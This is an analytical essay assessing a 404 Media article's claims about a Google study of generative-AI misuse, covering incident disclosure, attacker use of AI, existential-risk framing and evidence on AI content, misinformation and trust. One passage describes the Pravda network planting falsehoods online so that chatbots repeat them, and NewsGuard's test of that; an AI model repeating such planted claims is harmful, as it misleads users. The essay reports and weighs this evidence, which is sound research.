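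If the press misses an incident, the companies involved are unlikely to disclose it. In *Whose Risks Count*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In their filings, they had warned of the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. This is not surprising, because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. But for most of what Maiberg writes about, a dataset drawn from company filings would miss more than the press does.

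### Covert misuse

Technical misuse is different, because AI companies can observe some of it on their own systems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish reports on the attackers they detect, and Google's show a clear change since the misuse paper. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that up to January 2025 attackers had used Gemini mostly to work faster. By that November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers deploying malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while it ran. In May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. Google has also reported finding an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which uses a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Google believes this exploit was developed with AI,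 the first such case it has seen. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

Whether misuse is still "mostly low-tech" depends on which of the paper's findings the phrase refers to. In the researchers' taxonomy, a criminal who gets a chatbot to write malware is exploiting what it is built to do, just like someone who clones a voice. A large hidden population of such criminals would therefore not lower the nine-in-ten figure for exploitation, and might raise it, but it would undermine the separate finding that most misuse takes minimal technical expertise.

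Only hidden attacks on the AI systems themselves could undermine the nine-in-ten figure, and one kind has been reported. In February 2026, Google (2026) reported "frequent" attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models, which it calls a form of corporate espionage. The 2024 dataset has only one case of model extraction, which came from research. Google said it had not seen the most capable hacking groups, which often work for governments, attack leading models directly.

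These reports contain no totals to compare with the number of scams or fake nudes. They also come from a company that sells security services and sees mainly its own products and clients. Most people who misuse generative AI probably still do simple things with it, because far more people can. But the most common misuse was never a good guide to where the worst damage would come from, and by 2026 it is a poor description of what skilled attackers do.

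The label "low-tech" is also becoming harder to apply, since a better model lets an unskilled person do what used to take an expert. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 online safety specialists, who thought generative AI had lowered the barrier to producing harmful content and greatly increased the speed and scale of attacks. The specialists worked on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and extremism, and hacking was not one of the subjects. Their view supports Maiberg's point about scale but doesn't show what the press misses about covert attacks.

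### "Real harm" and existential risk

Maiberg makes a fair point about evidence when he contrasts the "real harm" in the Google paper with Altman's and Musk's warnings of existential risk. The women in the Patreon seller's pictures are real people, and we can believe that someone has wronged them without accepting a forecast.

Maiberg goes too far if he means that the paper shows which danger deserves more attention. A record of past incidents cannot rank them against a catastrophe that has never happened, because the catastrophe's count would be zero whether its probability was one in ten or one in a billion. Calling the warnings "self-serving" does not help his case either. Altman and Musk may well gain from making their products sound powerful, but a person can have a selfish reason to say something true. Google also sells generative AI, and Maiberg does not dismiss its researchers' findings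 for that reason.

The researchers do not treat the two concerns as rivals. They describe their study as a snapshot and expect misuse to change as models gain new abilities and act more independently. Two of them, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, also co-wrote a 2023 paper on how to test AI models for extreme risks, which the misuse paper cites.

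## The claim that generative AI is distorting shared reality

Maiberg opens his 404 Media article with its strongest claim, that generative AI could warp the public's shared picture of politics and science, and that "in many cases" it already does. He attributes both parts of the claim to the Google paper. But in the sentence he quotes, Marchal and colleagues write only that AI-generated content "could potentially" have this effect "if unaddressed". Their next sentence uses the word "already" to describe something narrower, the liar's dividend, which is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated.

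Maiberg had some basis for using the present tense. Elsewhere the researchers write that political publicity made with undisclosed AI "undermines public trust", and their conclusion mentions "far-reaching consequences" for trust and for the information ecosystem, meaning the sources and habits through which a public learns what is true. They did not draw these claims from their 191 cases, because they never measured what anyone believed before or after seeing a fake. The warning is therefore an argument about what such content is likely to do, and the evidence for it has to come from other research.

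### How the harm might spread

Marchal and colleagues think that masses of low-quality synthetic content may make people sceptical of all digital information and burden them with checking it. One news story in their dataset was about AI-generated travel guidebooks. A traveller who has bought one has reason to look up the author of the next guidebook, even if that author has visited the place.

The same content also contaminates the public data that search tools draw on. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how this can happen. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen, who did not exist. The propagandists did not need AI to invent Hansen, but hardly anything else online mentioned his name, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact when people asked about him.

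As an example of the liar's dividend, the researchers cite an Indian politician who called scandalous audio clips deepfakes. A review by Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler for the Munich Security Conference (2024) describes what appears to be the same case. In the clip, the politician criticised his own party, and independent fact-checkers found it authentic through forensic work that took more effort than his denial.

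### More synthetic content

A claim that AI is degrading public knowledge can mean four things: that people produce more synthetic content, that they see more of it, that they hold more false beliefs, or that they trust information less, even when it is true. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Music streaming shows the gap between how much AI content is produced and how much reaches people. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the service received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads at the peak. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams.

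Deezer attributes the low figure to its own policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists, so the figure might be much higher on a service that promoted them. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* put AI tracks at around 0.5% of streams and 34% of uploads in late 2025. Since then, their share of streams has at least doubled, while their share of uploads has grown by about half. But Deezer estimated in 2025 that up to 70% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, so many of these plays may have had no listener.

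The most careful measurement of how much AI text is being produced is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), by Visokay, Pan and colleagues. They sampled 5.1 million pages, dating from 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. AI detectors make mistakes, so the team measured false alarms on pages from before 2022 and missed AI writing on texts of known origin, then corrected for both. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, up from fewer than five a year in the two years before.

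Two other teams got different figures. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked 10,000 English pages Pew had collected in July 2026. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at newly published pages, which they took from the Internet Archive.

| Study | Pages examined | Share with AI text |
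|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 33% |

The estimates differ partly because some include pages written before ChatGPT existed. But two teams using the same archive and the same open detector, a month apart, put the AI share of English pages of any age at 10% and 33%. The detector caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text in tests, so correcting for missed text would raise Pew's 10% only to about 14%. Most of the remaining gap probably depends on how much AI editing each team required before it counted a page.

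These studies also don't show that the text is false. A hair salon that has a chatbot polish its list of services counts the same as a content farm.

### What people see

Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is most common on websites with the fewest links pointing to them. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of websites and on 11.6% in the most-linked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. On .gov and .edu sites, the figure was about 6%. The most-linked group holds only about 4% of pages, but someone clicking links at random would spend about 30% of their time there. The pages people typically read are therefore less likely to contain AI text than the typical page on the web. Well-linked sites also contain AI text, however. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 5% of new English Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated.

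Video platforms look worse. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 search results in Spain, Germany and Poland and found AI imagery in about 25% of results on TikTok and 5% on Instagram. More than 80% of that imagery looked photorealistic. In May 2026 the software company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and judged nearly 60% of the videos it was shown to be "AI slop", according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. Kapwing sells video-editing tools, and its reviewers classified the videos by eye. A new account also has no viewing history, so the test shows what TikTok offers new users rather than what its regular users watch.

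Synthetic video can be harmless, however, so the more relevant figure is how much of the false material people see uses AI. For its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback gathered 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. It then sampled 500 posts per platform in each of four EU countries, favouring posts with more views, and had professional fact-checkers assess them.

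Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that AI-generated images or video appeared in 24% of misinformation posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram. Together these AI posts had about 34 million views. Science Feedback calls this a rapidly growing phenomenon, but it had not measured the AI share before. Even on TikTok, about three-quarters of the misinformation posts used no AI imagery. Genuine pictures with false captions also outnumbered AI fakes in the fact checks from 2023.

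AI can also increase the amount of information people have in common. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared news readers whose searches returned AI answers with a control group. By the study's measure, readers with AI answers consumed about 50% more shared information per minute on the site. They also opened articles containing 6.8% more text in total, so the answers did not simply replace the journalism. This is a reason not to assume that more AI in the news reduces common ground, though the result concerns one kind of AI product on a news site, and more reading does not guarantee more accurate beliefs.

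### What people believe

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web had become less accurate as AI text spread. They used a language model to extract factual claims from sampled pages and had 50 people check them against reliable sources. Months with more AI text did not have a higher rate of false claims. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.19, and could easily be due to chance.

The test is fairly weak. It covers 33 monthly samples, so a correlation weaker than about 0.34 in either direction would not have been statistically significant. It also omits images, and it measures what pages claim, which may differ from what readers come to believe. The team did find that pages became more alike in meaning and more cheerful as AI text spread. If AI text is distorting the public's picture of the world, it may do so by narrowing the range of ideas available, a different problem from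 the impersonation and forged evidence that the Google researchers recorded.

Experiments come closer to measuring effects on belief. In *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) describe a South African study in which Wack and Parry showed participants deepfake messages supporting independence for the Cape region. A non-white speaker increased support for the movement only slightly, though the effect was larger when Black participants saw a Black speaker. Farooq and de Vreese found that research on the effects of AI disinformation consists mostly of experiments like this, with little testing in real conditions.

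### The case against alarm

Some researchers think the fear goes well beyond the evidence. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that journalists, among others, had greatly exaggerated the effect of generative AI on misinformation. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that the predicted effects did not happen in the 2024 elections and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

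The sceptics also offer reasons why so little happened. Persuading large numbers of people is hard, and many voters have firm preferences that new information, real or fake, doesn't change. Most disinformation reaches a small fraction of voters, most of them already partisan. Generative AI makes a lie cheaper to produce but does not supply an audience for it, and propagandists were already good at editing genuine footage to mislead. Carr and Köhler add that new laws, company safeguards and campaigners' fear for their reputations prevented some misuse. They also note that much of the AI content in the Pakistani, Indonesian and Indian elections, such as speeches by jailed candidates or messages in languages the candidate did not speak, was not meant to deceive.

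Farooq and de Vreese cite a count that suggests otherwise. Of 50 countries that held national elections in 2024, 80% had cases of AI-generated election content, and researchers described 69% of the cases as harmful. But this is again a count of incidents, and the effects on voters could still be very small.

The sceptics' evidence is also incomplete, because election results are a blunt way to detect changes in belief. The Munich Security Conference review compared results with poll predictions, a method that misses small effects and any fake that changed minds before the polls were taken. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording had the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party discussing how to rig the vote. The party then lost unexpectedly, and nobody knows how much the recording contributed. Maiberg's claim also covers science, and election results don't measure what people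 believe about vaccines or the climate.

Conditions have also changed since 2024. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) argues, against the sceptics, that the calm of that year "should not be mistaken for stability". One of Carr and Köhler's explanations was that AI fakes still had room for improvement, which could reassure people only until the fakes improved.

The argument about audiences has also weakened, because a falsehood in a chatbot's answer can reach people without being posted by someone with a following. Around half of US adults now use chatbots, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people use them to find or create election information.

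Some propagandists write directly for chatbots. Sadeghi describes the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, mainly to influence search engines and AI models. In March 2025 her employer, NewsGuard, tested false claims from the network on ten leading chatbots, which repeated them a third of the time. Blocking the sites would not be enough, because the network republishes claims also available elsewhere.

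NewsGuard built its test around falsehoods it already knew, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a product for this problem. The chatbots did well on heavily reported events, and all but one correctly identified the massacre in Bucha as a Russian atrocity. They are weaker on obscure subjects and in smaller languages, where a few planted pages can make up most of what is available. Such errors are also hard for outsiders to study, because a private conversation leaves no public post for a fact-checker to find.

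### Trust and the liar's dividend

People do try to use the liar's dividend. In September 2025 Donald Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI, after his team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench* (2026). Calling real images fake can also be a way to attack someone. In 2024 a claim spread that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake, although thousands of people had been there, according to the Atlantic Council (2024).

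It is less clear whether the excuse works. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol declared that footage of him was AI-generated, but investigators found it genuine. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed public responses to his post and found that only 1.9% both trusted him and believed that AI was involved. But the responses showed more uncertainty than those to a real deepfake in the same study. Such a denial may help a politician even if few people believe it, as long as enough of them become unsure whether the recording is real. People who respond to a politician's post don't represent the general public, so the 1.9% figure is weak evidence of how the excuse would work elsewhere.

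Trust in general is harder to link to AI. Carr and Köhler describe falling trust in media and public institutions as a worldwide trend, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible. In the survey by Dolezal and colleagues, about 75% of 303 US adults agreed that they were seeing false information more often as AI content spread. But the published shares for agreement, neutrality and disagreement add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. Across all the harms in the survey, people who rarely used AI were more likely than regular users to believe AI was making the internet worse. Their worry may come partly from what they have heard about AI, but distrust may also have led them to avoid it.

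Two experiments described by Farooq and de Vreese suggest that warning people about AI disinformation can also reduce their trust in real news. Dobber and colleagues expected Dutch participants to rely more on journalism after reading news articles about generative AI and disinformation, but articles that stressed the threat lowered their trust in journalism. Tulin and colleagues showed a representative sample of Canadian adults a short video on how people use AI to make political disinformation. Viewers then found both disinformation and real news less credible.

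This is a problem for the headline's claim about AI "breaking reality", and a bigger one for the Google researchers, because the Canadian video closely resembles the prebunking they recommend. If most of the news a person sees is genuine, even a small loss of belief in real stories could outweigh the benefit of catching a few fakes.
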